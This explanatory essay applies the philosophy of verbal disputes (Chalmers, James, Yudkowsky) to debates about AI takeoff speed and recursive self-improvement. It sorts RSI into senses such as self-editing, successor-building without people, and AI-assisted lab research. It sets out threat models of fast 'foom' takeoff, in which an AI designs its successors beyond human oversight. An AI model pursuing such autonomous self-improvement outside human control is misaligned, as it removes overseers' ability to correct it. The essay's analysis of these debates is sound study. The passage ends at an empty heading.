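# Verbal disputes in arguments about AI takeoff and self-improvement

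## What is AI takeoff, and how can people only seem to disagree about it?

AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasts of how long that would take run from hours to decades. The length matters because a takeoff of twenty years, unlike one of a week, would give governments time to pass laws and researchers time to learn from failures. People argue about this mostly in blog posts, forum threads and technical reports, using shared terms whose meanings are less settled than they seem.

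The idea goes back to 1965 and the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing. His argument fits in two sentences. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. Those could design better ones in turn, and would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and writers still use the phrase for runaway growth in AI ability because better AI builds still better AI. (MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, from a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the passage in full.)

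Good's intelligence explosion, which he thought would "unquestionably" follow, requires each gain in intelligence to bring a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers named this assumption the proportionality thesis in 2010. If the design problems get harder faster than the machines get better, the process peters out. Good's premises also set no timescale. They could hold whether each generation of machines took five years or an afternoon to design the next. So a person can accept the intelligence explosion and still expect a long takeoff. A person can also expect a takeoff without an explosion, if people keep building bigger computers until the machines running on them are far past human ability.

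Two more terms mark roughly where a takeoff begins and ends, though definitions of both differ. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work. *Superintelligence* means AI far better than the best people at nearly every mental task. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms that 28 publications have used for these ideas since Good. Chalmers's entry puts superintelligence at least as far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse. The entry for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, requires only that the system be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A machine might meet the *AI 2027* definition years before one meets Chalmers's, so two people could agree about every machine ever built and still date the end of the takeoff years apart.

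### How developers build a current AI system

Arguments about AI improving AI are easier to follow if you know the parts of an AI system. The core of a system such as Anthropic's Claude is a neural network, a huge calculation that takes in text and predicts what text should come next. The numbers that determine how the calculation runs are called *weights*, and they store what the network has learned. Instead of writing the weights themselves, people write *training code*, an ordinary program that runs the network on an enormous amount of text, measures how far off each prediction is, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

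After many repetitions of this, the network predicts well, and developers usually add another stage of training. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as writing software that has to pass a set of tests, and the training code shifts the weights towards whatever produced the right answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with several of the past year's gains, particularly in coding and mathematics. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so talking to the model does not change them.

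Weights alone produce only text. To act, a model needs a *scaffold*, the ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next command. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, shows how much a scaffold can matter. In the chatbot years, the company's engineers copied code out of a chat window by hand, and the amount of code each engineer added per day stayed flat through 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The weights also improved over those years, so the scaffold does not explain the whole rise.

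OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes making the next model as a series of steps. Researchers think up a possible improvement, write tests of model performance, build the infrastructure to try the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and include the ideas that worked in a main training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest, and so can a shortage of computing hardware.

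AI now works on many of these links, which makes it less clear what counts as "self-improvement". For instance, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude rewrote training code, which is used to produce AI systems, but this code was for a different, much smaller model, and Claude's own weights did not change. Someone who calls this AI improving AI and someone who says nothing improved itself can both describe every detail of the exercise correctly.

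### The man, the tree and the squirrel

William James opened his lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907) with a dispute of this kind from a camping trip. He had come back from a walk to find his companions arguing about an imaginary squirrel clinging to a tree trunk, with a man standing on the opposite side. The man moves quickly round the tree to try to see the squirrel, but it moves just as fast in the opposite direction and always keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, and the squirrel is on the tree, but does he go round the squirrel? The campers were evenly divided and would not change their minds, and each side wanted James to give it a majority.

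James said it depended on what they meant by "going round". If they meant passing from the squirrel's north to its east, south, west and north again, the man does go round it. If they meant being first in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, he doesn't, because the squirrel keeps its belly turned towards him the whole way. Most of the party thought this had calmed the dispute, but one or two of the more heated campers called it a "shuffling evasion" and said they had meant plain honest English "round".

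The campers were having what philosophers call a *verbal dispute*, an apparent disagreement about the world that arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. This definition follows Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes*, which describes James's squirrel as perhaps the most famous case in philosophy. Both sides agreed on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment, so a film of the chase would not have changed anyone's vote.

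The word "wholly" matters because many disputes are partly about a word and partly about a fact. The disputed sentence alone doesn't show whether a dispute is about a word, a fact or both. Chalmers imagines two people who agree that the man went round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. They would also disagree about "the man goes round the squirrel", but they could settle the matter by looking at the animal.

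The campers who wanted plain English had a better point than James allowed. "Go round" may have one correct meaning in English, in which case one camp was right and the other was misusing the phrase. Chalmers considers a version of this and still counts the dispute as verbal. That seems correct, because learning the correct meaning would have taught the losing camp nothing about the squirrel.

Writers on AI have had their own versions of "going round" for decades, and *singularity* is one example. In the entries that Cunningham collected, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used the word in 1993 for the point at which superhuman intelligence arrives and our old models of the world stop working, with the end of the human era shortly after. The economist William Nordhaus used it in 2021 for the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. Suppose two people both expect superhuman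 machines by 2035, and both expect shortages of factories and power stations to hold growth to 10 percent. They have the same forecast, but the one using Vinge's sense says that a singularity is coming, and the one using Nordhaus's says that it isn't. The opposite mistake is harder to catch. Two people can both say that a singularity is coming when one expects the end of the human era and the other expects very fast economic growth, and because they seem to agree, neither has any reason to ask what the other means.

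### Why the question matters in late 2026

AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research, so people have begun to argue over whether "self-improvement" has already started. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. OpenAI reported that by mid-August, agents (models that carry out tasks through a scaffold) in its research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, though people still set the priorities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11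 weeks examining Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. These numbers are open to dispute, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, both accept the doubling. Mowshowitz treats full recursive self-improvement (improvement that raises the ability to improve further) as still ahead, while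 invertedpassion argues that a crude form is already happening. It's not obvious that they disagree about anything going on inside Anthropic.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay, describes the positions of three people who recur in the older arguments. Robin Hanson, an economist, thought that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, through many inventions by many people over decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, expected a leap to superintelligence that would take between a few hours and a few years. People in this debate call such a leap *foom* when it happens inside a single system or project. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took up the gradualist side from Hanson. He expects growth that becomes enormous but passes through visible intermediate stages, though he has put the chance of a fast takeoff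 at about one in three.

Unlike the dispute over James's squirrel, the disagreement among these three views is about more than words. James held that in a serious dispute, it must make a practical difference which side is right, and here the difference is large. If Christiano is right, people will be able to test AI systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and involve governments before the worst happens. If Yudkowsky is right, people must finish the safety work beforehand, with no chance to learn by trial and error. But even people with substantial disagreements can spend a long exchange arguing only about what "recursive", "general" or "slow" means, while believing they are arguing about the future. The remedy, which Chalmers turned into a method, is to ask what the parties would still disagree about if they couldn't use the disputed word.

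## How can one tell whether a dispute is only about words?

On the simplest definition, a dispute is verbal when the two sides use one sentence to mean different things. One person asserts the sentence, meaning p, and the other denies it, taking it to mean q. Both would accept p and reject q if someone spelled the two out. James's campers seem to fit this definition well enough, but Chalmers finds it too narrow because people don't fully control what their words mean.

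*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) quotes an example from *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* (Jackson 2014). Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a German, says that there are far fewer. The German word *Billion* means a million million, a thousand times the American billion, and Guido assumes that the English word means the same. The two men agree about how many people there are. But Guido is speaking English, and he intends "billion" to mean whatever English speakers mean by it. So he has claimed that the earth holds far fewer than seven thousand million people, which is false and contradicts what Fozzy said. On the simple definition this is not a verbal dispute, since one man asserts what the other denies, even though looking up "billion" in a dictionary would settle it.

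The campers who wanted plain English "round" raise the same difficulty. Chalmers adds that people often can't spell out p and q. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish but grants that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the naturalist Linnaeus could agree about everything inside a whale without either having a tidy definition of "fish".

On Chalmers's own definition, a dispute is verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. This avoids the problem because it depends on what the speakers believe about their words. Guido has a false belief about "billion", Fozzy has a true one, and their dispute has no other source. The disagreement about meaning has to explain the dispute, not just trigger it. If two colleagues quarrel over the meaning of a word and then contradict each other about everything out of spite, their later disputes aren't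 verbal.

The dispute would be partly verbal if Guido also believed that the earth had only six thousand million people. Correcting his English would then remove his reason for saying "far fewer", but he and Fozzy would still disagree about the population. The same kind of confusion can produce a merely verbal agreement, as when two people both expect a "singularity" but mean different things by it.

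Cohnitz objects that Chalmers's definition requires speakers to have beliefs, at least tacit ones, about the meaning of every word they use. Research suggests that children learn to use words before they can make judgments about them. Chalmers had allowed for such doubts by offering a rougher check, which is to ask whether the parties would agree about the sentence if they agreed about the word. In his lecture slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, he notes that people who agree on the meaning of "planet" will agree on whether Pluto is one, whereas people who agree on the meaning of "killed" may still disagree on whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

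### Banning the word

It's often hard to find out what someone means by a word, even for the person who is using it. Chalmers's method of elimination gets round this by taking the word away:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with any synonyms that nobody disputes.
2. Using the words that remain, look for another sentence that the parties disagree about. This disagreement must be part of the original dispute and must not itself be verbal.
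3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead.
4. If it's unclear whether the new disagreement is verbal, ban its key word too and repeat.
5. If there is no such sentence, the original dispute was wholly verbal, unless the language has run out of words for stating it.

Chalmers's first example is the argument over whether O. J. Simpson, the American football star whom a jury acquitted of murder in 1995, was a murderer. If the two sides stop using the word "murderer", they can still disagree about whether Simpson slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. That disagreement was part of the original dispute, so the dispute was about more than a word.

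Two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may well agree, once the word "planet" is banned, about Pluto's size, its orbit and everything else in its neighbourhood. They might still disagree about whether astronomers should use words in whatever way is most useful to science or respect tradition. Settling that could settle the argument over Pluto, but only by settling how to use "planet", and Chalmers doesn't count a disagreement that works this way as showing that the dispute is about more than words. If he did, a disagreement over who was president of the astronomical society could make the Pluto dispute factual, provided that both sides let the president decide what words mean.

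For the second step, Chalmers gives a test of whether one disagreement is part of another. A disagreement over the new sentence counts as part of the original dispute if reasonable parties would agree about the old sentence once they agreed about the new one, whether they decided the new one was true or false. The test sometimes picks out a real disagreement that is related to a verbal dispute but not part of it, because changing someone's mind about one thing can change it about others. Chalmers doesn't mind this much, because the parties still end up with something better to argue about. But it means that finding a real disagreement is weaker evidence that the original dispute was more than verbal than it first seems.

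### Numbering the meanings

Many disputes take the form "What is X?", and Chalmers has a version of the method for these, called the subscript gambit. One bans the word X, replaces it with X₁ and X₂, one for each side's definition, and asks what the parties still disagree about.

His main example is free will. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism were true, that is, even if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything that happens. Incompatibilists think they couldn't. A compatibilist might say that freedom is the ability to do what one wants (freedom₁), and an incompatibilist might say that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices (freedom₂). The two may then agree that determinism permits freedom₁ and rules out freedom₂, which seems to end the argument.

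If the incompatibilist about free will holds that nobody is morally responsible for anything without freedom₂, and the compatibilist denies it, then their disagreement was real and they now have a clearer statement of it. But they may instead agree that freedom₁ brings a modest degree of moral responsibility, and that only freedom₂ would bring the higher degree that could justify punishing people because they deserve to suffer. Then they disagree only about how much responsibility a person needs before the phrase "free will" applies.

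Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is arguing. Chalmers suggests that the philosophers P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson really disagree about moral responsibility, while J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may agree about it and differ over what to call free will. All four took positions on the same sentence, "free will is compatible with determinism". So one has to ask whether a dispute over the sentence is verbal between two particular people, given everything else they believe. Likewise, if two bloggers' argument over "AI is already improving itself" or "takeoff will be slow" is verbal, the next pair to argue about the same sentence may still really disagree.

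Some people will accept all of this and still want to know whether freedom₁ or freedom₂ is *really* freedom. Chalmers says this could be a perfectly good question about English, which linguists or psychologists could settle by studying how people talk and think. But once the parties agree on everything else about freedom₁ and freedom₂, including how valuable each one is, they would learn nothing more about human choices from the answer. He calls it "fetishistic" to put great value on knowing the answer anyway.

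### The party-game version

Yudkowsky (2008) published a very similar method in *Taboo Your Words*, three years before Chalmers's paper. Chalmers had already used his in a 2005 conference talk, "65,536 Definitions of Physicalism", and neither cites the other, so they seem to have reached the idea separately. Yudkowsky takes the name from a party game in which a player has to get a partner to say a word, such as "baseball", without using that word or five related ones.

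In his main example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. If they can't use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it causes no auditory experiences, which don't conflict. If "acoustic vibrations" also caused trouble, they could drop that phrase too and talk about pressure waves, and if necessary replace "wave" with the wave equation.

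Yudkowsky is at least as interested in apparent agreement that hides a conflict. Albert and Barry might both call Socrates human, although Albert's concept of a human implies that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock and Barry's implies that he won't. Because they use the same word, they might not notice that they expect different things to happen. Yudkowsky guesses that if someone asked a group of self-described futurists whether we'd have artificial intelligence in thirty years, at least half would say yes and congratulate themselves on their consensus. He suspects that they would find quite a conflict if they had to describe what they expected to see without words like "computers" or "think".

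Yudkowsky's advice partly conflicts with the subscript gambit, because he warns against inventing a new word to replace the forbidden one, and "freedom₁" is a new word. He wants people to describe what they would observe and the mechanisms behind it. He also forbids more words. For free will, his list includes "choose", "act", "decide", "determined" and "responsible", but Chalmers finds that moral responsibility is what some philosophers still disagree about. A ban that wide could stop the Strawsons from stating their disagreement. The stricter rule causes much less trouble with AI forecasts, because people can usually state their expectations in terms of dates, tasks and quantities of hardware.

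### When the language runs out of words

The method has one built-in exception, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only predicate is "tall", banning that word leaves speakers unable to say anything about anyone's height, even though two of them could have really disagreed about whether someone was tall.

Banning a disputed word to see whether any disagreement remains may not work for a few English words. Suppose a follower of Kant thinks an act is right if it conforms to a certain kind of duty, and a consequentialist thinks it is right if it has the best consequences. If "right" is banned, they will disagree about what people ought to do. If "ought" is banned too, they will use another moral word. Once every moral word is banned, they may agree on all the remaining facts about the act and be unable to state what they still disagree about. The method would then count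 their dispute as verbal, but Chalmers thinks it plainly needn't be. He says the same about whether mice are conscious, where banning "conscious" leads to "have experiences" and then to "there is something it is like to be a mouse". In his terms, such disputes have reached bedrock.

The exception for bedrock concepts would make the method useless if anyone could claim it at will. Chalmers says people can claim it only rarely. If two people agree on everything about an object that they can state without the word "car" or its synonyms, and still disagree about whether it's a car, they are arguing about the word. He admits he has no foolproof way to tell which concepts are bedrock, and philosophers dispute some of his examples. Daniel Dennett, for example, held that once we know everything about what a mind does, such as what it can discriminate and report, no further question about consciousness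 remains.

"Recursive", "slow" and "its own code" are much more like "car" than like "ought", because speakers can restate their claims without these terms. Someone who says that a takeoff will be slow can give a number of years instead, and someone who says that a program rewrote its own code can say which files changed. "True AI" could be an exception if the speaker means a machine that has conscious experiences. Arguments about how much risk people ought to accept may also reach bedrock, where the disagreement can't be restated in more basic terms.

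### Rival definitions

The philosopher Eli Hirsch, who thinks that many disputes about which objects exist are verbal, uses a thought experiment to identify verbal disputes. He imagines that each party lives in a community where everyone talks the way that party does. The dispute is verbal if the parties, interpreting both languages correctly, would agree that each of them speaks the truth in their own language. Guido's dispute is verbal by this test. In a country full of Guidos, "billion" would mean a million million, so the sentence "The earth has far fewer than seven billion people" would be true.

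Chalmers thinks that Hirsch's criterion misses other verbal disputes. Suppose Sue said something false but believed it. One person says she didn't lie. Another says she did, carelessly assuming that any false statement is a lie, but would take it back after a little thought about what lying is. They agree about what Sue said, what she believed and how badly she behaved, so Chalmers counts the dispute as verbal. But the careless speaker has the ordinary concept of a lie and has misapplied it. A whole community of such speakers would also have the ordinary concept, and would be wrong about Sue in their own language. Hirsch's criterion would therefore count the disagreement as real.

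The criterion can also count a substantive dispute as verbal. Hirsch holds that interpreting people correctly means interpreting them charitably, without attributing certain kinds of mistake to them. Chalmers imagines one thoughtful, well-informed community that says only humans are conscious and another that says flies are. A charitable interpreter would conclude that they mean different things by "conscious". That may be right, but the two communities may instead mean the same thing and disagree about whether flies are conscious. An interpreter who always assumes that intelligent people are right will treat all their disagreements as verbal.

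Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, argues that Hirsch was interested only in verbal disputes where both sides' ways of speaking are equally good. One example is the dispute over whether an object that lasts through time has temporal parts, as a film has scenes. Hirsch thinks that either side could say everything it believes in the other's language without losing anything. Ordinary misunderstandings are often different, as with Guido's use of "billion", which is a mistake in English.

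Carrie Jenkins's definition doesn't refer to beliefs about meaning, so it avoids the objection about children. *Merely Verbal Disputes* (Jenkins 2014) defines a merely verbal dispute as one in which the parties are sincere and appear to disagree, but don't disagree over the subject matter. They only appear to disagree because they use some part of language differently.

It isn't always clear what the subject matter is, though. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, gives an example based on a 2016 conversation. Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan says 69.8%. They argue until it emerges that Aidan meant the Alaska primary and Evan meant the one in Hawaii, and that both had the right figure. They disagreed about the subject matter if it was "the election", but not if it was the two primaries. Miller complains that Jenkins gives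 no principled way to choose. He would replace subject matter with *common ground*, the set of things that everyone in a conversation accepts and takes everyone else to accept. Both figures belonged to the common ground, and neither speaker realised that the other was stating part of it.

Inga Vermeulen makes the same complaint about Jenkins, and she also objects to definitions like Chalmers's that depend on the meaning of the disputed sentence. She thinks these definitions miss some cases and require more theory than necessary. Her own definition is based on what each speaker means to convey. On this 2018 definition, which Miller quotes, a dispute is verbal when the parties use the same sentence to convey different things, neither believes anything that conflicts with what the other is conveying, and each takes the other to be denying what he or she meant.

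Chalmers's and Vermeulen's definitions differ on slips of the tongue. Suppose, to adapt another example that Cohnitz quotes, that Rolf says Kirk Douglas was menacing in a film when he means Burt Lancaster, and Scooter replies, "No, he wasn't." If Rolf has the two actors' names mixed up, he has a false belief about a name, and Chalmers's definition covers the dispute. If Rolf knows both names and just said the wrong one, he and Scooter don't disagree about what any word means, so Vermeulen's definition covers the dispute but Chalmers's doesn't. However, Miller points out that Vermeulen's definition doesn't cover the case of Aidan and Evan, who used different sentences.

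There may be no definition of a verbal dispute that gets every case right. *A Puzzle About Disputes and Disagreements* (2015) shows that four individually plausible principles for sorting verbal disputes from genuine ones can't all be true. But the method of elimination, which Chalmers offers as a rule of thumb, doesn't require a definition, and it works on the awkward cases too. If Aidan and Evan couldn't use the phrase "the election", they would name their states and stop arguing.

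### Calling a dispute verbal to get rid of it

People sometimes call a dispute verbal because they want it to end. Knoll says that anyone who makes this charge against philosophers bears a heavy burden of proof, because it implies that people who choose their words carefully have been arguing about nothing. The burden should be just as heavy for a charge against people who have spent years writing about AI takeoff.

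Even if a dispute is merely verbal, the question it seems to be about may be a real one. Jackson describes how philosophers have argued that the dispute over whether mental properties are identical to properties of the brain is merely verbal, and that there is therefore no real question of whether they are identical. Jackson and Knoll both think that this kind of inference is too hasty. Fozzy and Guido, for example, had a verbal dispute about the number of people on earth, which is a factual question. People can also have a real disagreement over an empty question. Whether the pope is a bachelor may be empty, since it depends on whether "bachelor" covers men whose office forbids them to marry, but two people could still really disagree about it if one thought that the pope had a wife and the other knew that he didn't. So showing that two people talked past each other about the speed of takeoff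 wouldn't settle how fast takeoff will be, or whether anyone else disagrees about it.

Whether anything depends on the answer is also an imperfect test. Chalmers treats pointlessness as a sign of a verbal dispute, but he notes that some pointless disputes are factual. For example, nobody has any use for knowing whether the number of odd digits in the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi is odd or even, but there is a right answer. And some disputes over words are worth having, such as when a law contains the word, or when people are really arguing about how they ought to use it (philosophers call this metalinguistic negotiation).

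Old exchanges are harder to judge than live ones because the participants aren't there to restate their views. A reader who rephrases an exchange without the disputed word and finds no disagreement left may have overlooked one. It's fairer to reserve the label "wholly verbal" for old exchanges where the participants' own writings show that they expected the same things to happen.

### Four verdicts

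A dispute can be wholly verbal, partly verbal or substantive, and an agreement in words can hide a difference. The same sentence can give rise to all four cases. Suppose Ruth and Omar are discussing whether AGI will exist by 2030. Ruth always uses "AGI" to mean a machine that can do any office job, while Omar sometimes means one that can do manual jobs as well.

| Verdict | What they say | What they expect, with "AGI" banned |
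|---|---|---|
| Wholly verbal | Ruth says yes. Omar, who requires manual work, says no. | Both expect machines to do office jobs by 2030 and manual jobs in 2040. |
| Partly verbal | Ruth says yes. Omar, who requires manual work, says no. | Ruth expects office jobs by 2030 and Omar in 2035. Both expect manual jobs in 2040. |
| Substantive | Ruth says yes. Omar, who means only office work, says no. | Ruth expects office jobs by 2030 and Omar in 2035. |
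| Verbal agreement | Both say yes, but Omar requires manual work. | Both expect office jobs by 2030. Omar expects manual jobs by then too, and Ruth not until 2040. |

In the partly verbal case, Ruth and Omar would agree if both used Omar's meaning, since neither expects machines to do manual jobs by 2030. If both used Ruth's meaning, their forecasts would still be five years apart.

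## What do people mean by "self-improvement"?

In Cunningham's catalogue of definitions, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" first appears in a 2007 paper by Yudkowsky. He was writing about a "seed AI", a program that people would design to understand and modify itself. Most terms in the catalogue were only used by the people who coined them, but this one slowly spread to other writers. Cunningham quotes it from only five of the 28 publications, and three of those five date from 2026.

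That sample is too small to measure the phrase's popularity, but it does show that over 19 years the "self" went from meaning a running program to meaning a company and its staff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase in 2014 for an early AI that designs an improved version of itself. In June 2026, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark used it for an AI that designs and develops its successor with no human help. In his newsletter the same month, Clark also allowed a looser version, in which AI steadily raises "the productivity of the AI labs themselves".

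The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) "erupted on social media" after Anthropic's June report, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By September, reporters were explaining it to the public, but they disagreed about how much people could still be doing. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) defined it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance", while Fortune (2026) allowed "little human intervention". In Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the AI only "helps develop" more capable AI. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who also uses the term for AI that helps train its successors, suspected that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI". If AI was helping OpenAI's researchers while people still ran the research, RSI had arrived by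 Help Net Security's definition but not by Scribner's.

### Four senses

The subscript gambit gives each meaning its own number. People have used RSI for at least four things:

- RSI₁ is self-editing. A running system examines its own thinking and changes it, as a person might if they could enlarge their own working memory.
- RSI₂ is successor-building. An AI designs and trains the next AI, and no people take part.
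- RSI₃ is assisted development. AI speeds up the people who build AI.
- RSI₄ is collective improvement. A whole economy or culture improves its tools, including the tools it uses to make other tools.

RSI₄ doesn't require AI, and has been going on since people first used stone tools to make better stone tools. RSI₁ requires a kind of self-knowledge that current models lack. Claude, for example, can read code but has no special insight into its own weights.

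Anthropic's exercise in speeding up a small model's training code is RSI₃, because people chose the task and wrote the checks. It isn't RSI₁ or RSI₂, because it doesn't change Claude or produce its successor.

The numbers clarify what "self" covers, but not whether an improvement is recursive, meaning that each gain helps produce the next. For example, an AI system could double the speed of a company's research once and never speed it up again.

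### Other ways to split the term

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, distinguishes three kinds of software and focuses on the third. Self-modifying software rewrites its code without getting any better, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. Self-improving software gets better, but the gains tend to run out. His example is a program that makes other programs more efficient. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second and, after a few more rounds, nothing. Recursively self-improving software would get better at improving itself, and could replace its whole approach several times. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015. A system that bought more memory wouldn't qualify, but one that engineered a faster kind of memory might.

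He also saw the trouble with "self". If a program replaces most of its code in every generation, it's unclear what has been there all along to be improved. He suggested reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement", in which a system creates a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. That moves the idea from RSI₁ towards RSI₂. (Salvaggio was still asking what the "self" was in November 2026.)

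Yampolskiy found it harder to classify human programmers who use ever better software tools. He wrote that "we can't really talk about self-improvement" in this case because the programmers themselves stay the same, but in the next sentence he classified such teams as "Indirect" RSI. Since then, writers have sometimes counted RSI₃ as self-improvement and sometimes not.

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is a mistake that people now use "RSI" whenever AI automates AI research. When Yudkowsky wrote about RSI in 2008, he meant an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on, which is RSI₁. Someone replying to Lermen proposed keeping the term for both and adding an adjective. *Introspective* RSI would be a system studying and changing its own thinking, while *extrospective* RSI would be AIs doing what human researchers do now, such as reading papers and running experiments.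 This person saw little point in fighting over the term "RSI" by itself, since so many people already use it broadly.

Another proposal, from 2026, separates *easy* RSI from *hard* RSI. In easy RSI, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In hard RSI, an AI changes its own design, not just the values of its weights, and becomes more efficient while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. Someone asked how an AI that "creates a new version of itself" differs from one that creates a successor. The answer was that hard RSI would preserve everything the AI had learned, whereas a successor starts its training from scratch.

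Clark distinguishes two versions of recursive self-improvement (RSI): *maximalist* RSI, where an AI is smart enough to design its successor autonomously, and *prosaic* RSI, where AI labs become more productive and the gains compound.

These pairs draw different distinctions. Clark's pair separates RSI₂ from RSI₃ and leaves out RSI₁. "Extrospective" covers both RSI₂ and RSI₃, so it doesn't distinguish a lab with no human researchers from one whose researchers have good tools. An AI that found and fixed a flaw in its own weights would be doing introspective RSI but not hard RSI. Replacing an ambiguous term with one of these pairs therefore helps only if the pair separates the meanings that the two people arguing have in mind.

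### "Not there yet" and "early signs"

In the first week of June 2026, the two leading American labs seemed to contradict each other about whether recursive self-improvement had begun. Anthropic wrote, "We are not there yet." OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of proposals for US law, reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". Neither was answering the other, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had seen something Anthropic hadn't.

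Anthropic defined the term as a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which is RSI₂. OpenAI defined it as a situation "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI", which is RSI₃.

If the word is banned, each company accepts the other's claim. Anthropic wrote in the same report that AI was already accelerating the development of AI systems. OpenAI wrote in September that people still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still describing humans as "central to AI development" in November. The apparent dispute over whether RSI had begun was therefore wholly verbal.

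OpenAI doesn't always keep to its own definition. In its June proposals, it also asks the government to measure "progress toward RSI", which is odd if RSI is just acceleration and has already started. In November 2025, OpenAI had written of getting "closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement", and in September 2026 it said it didn't yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* describes a team building systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research, so "RSI" in the team's name covers both RSI₃ and RSI₂. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company wants people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". This makes sense for RSI₃ but not for RSI₂, which by definition has no people in the loop.

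On the most charitable reading, OpenAI sees a single process that starts with RSI₃ and ends in RSI₂, and uses "full" for the end of it. Anthropic describes much the same process, so the companies may differ only over whether to call its early stages RSI. But the sceptics disagree about whether RSI₃ leads to RSI₂, which is a factual question.

*RSI Is the New AGI* describes observers who see a large gap between today's coding agents, which take requests from human engineers, and agents that would manage the whole effort. It includes among them Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who wrote that he was "not that RSI pilled compared to some of y'all", and Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks".

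| | Does AI already speed up AI development? (RSI₃) | Does AI already build its successors without people? (RSI₂) | Will it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Research is heading there, but nobody there knows how to do it safely yet |
| Brundage | Not stated | No | Less convinced than many of his peers |
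| Barnett | Not stated | No | Data and compute stand in the way |

None of the four says that RSI₁ has begun, and RSI₄ isn't in dispute. The people in the table don't contradict each other about the present. They do differ about the future, although Brundage's remark is too short to show by how much. Barnett's objection is easier to restate without the disputed word, as the claim that AI researchers could run short of training data and hardware for experiments, however clever they were.

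The same numbering helps clarify the disagreement between Mowshowitz and invertedpassion. The "crude form" of recursive improvement that invertedpassion sees is AI agents helping with every part of training new models, such as interviewing the experts who design practice tasks. This is RSI₃, and Mowshowitz could agree with all of it.

### What if the people left?

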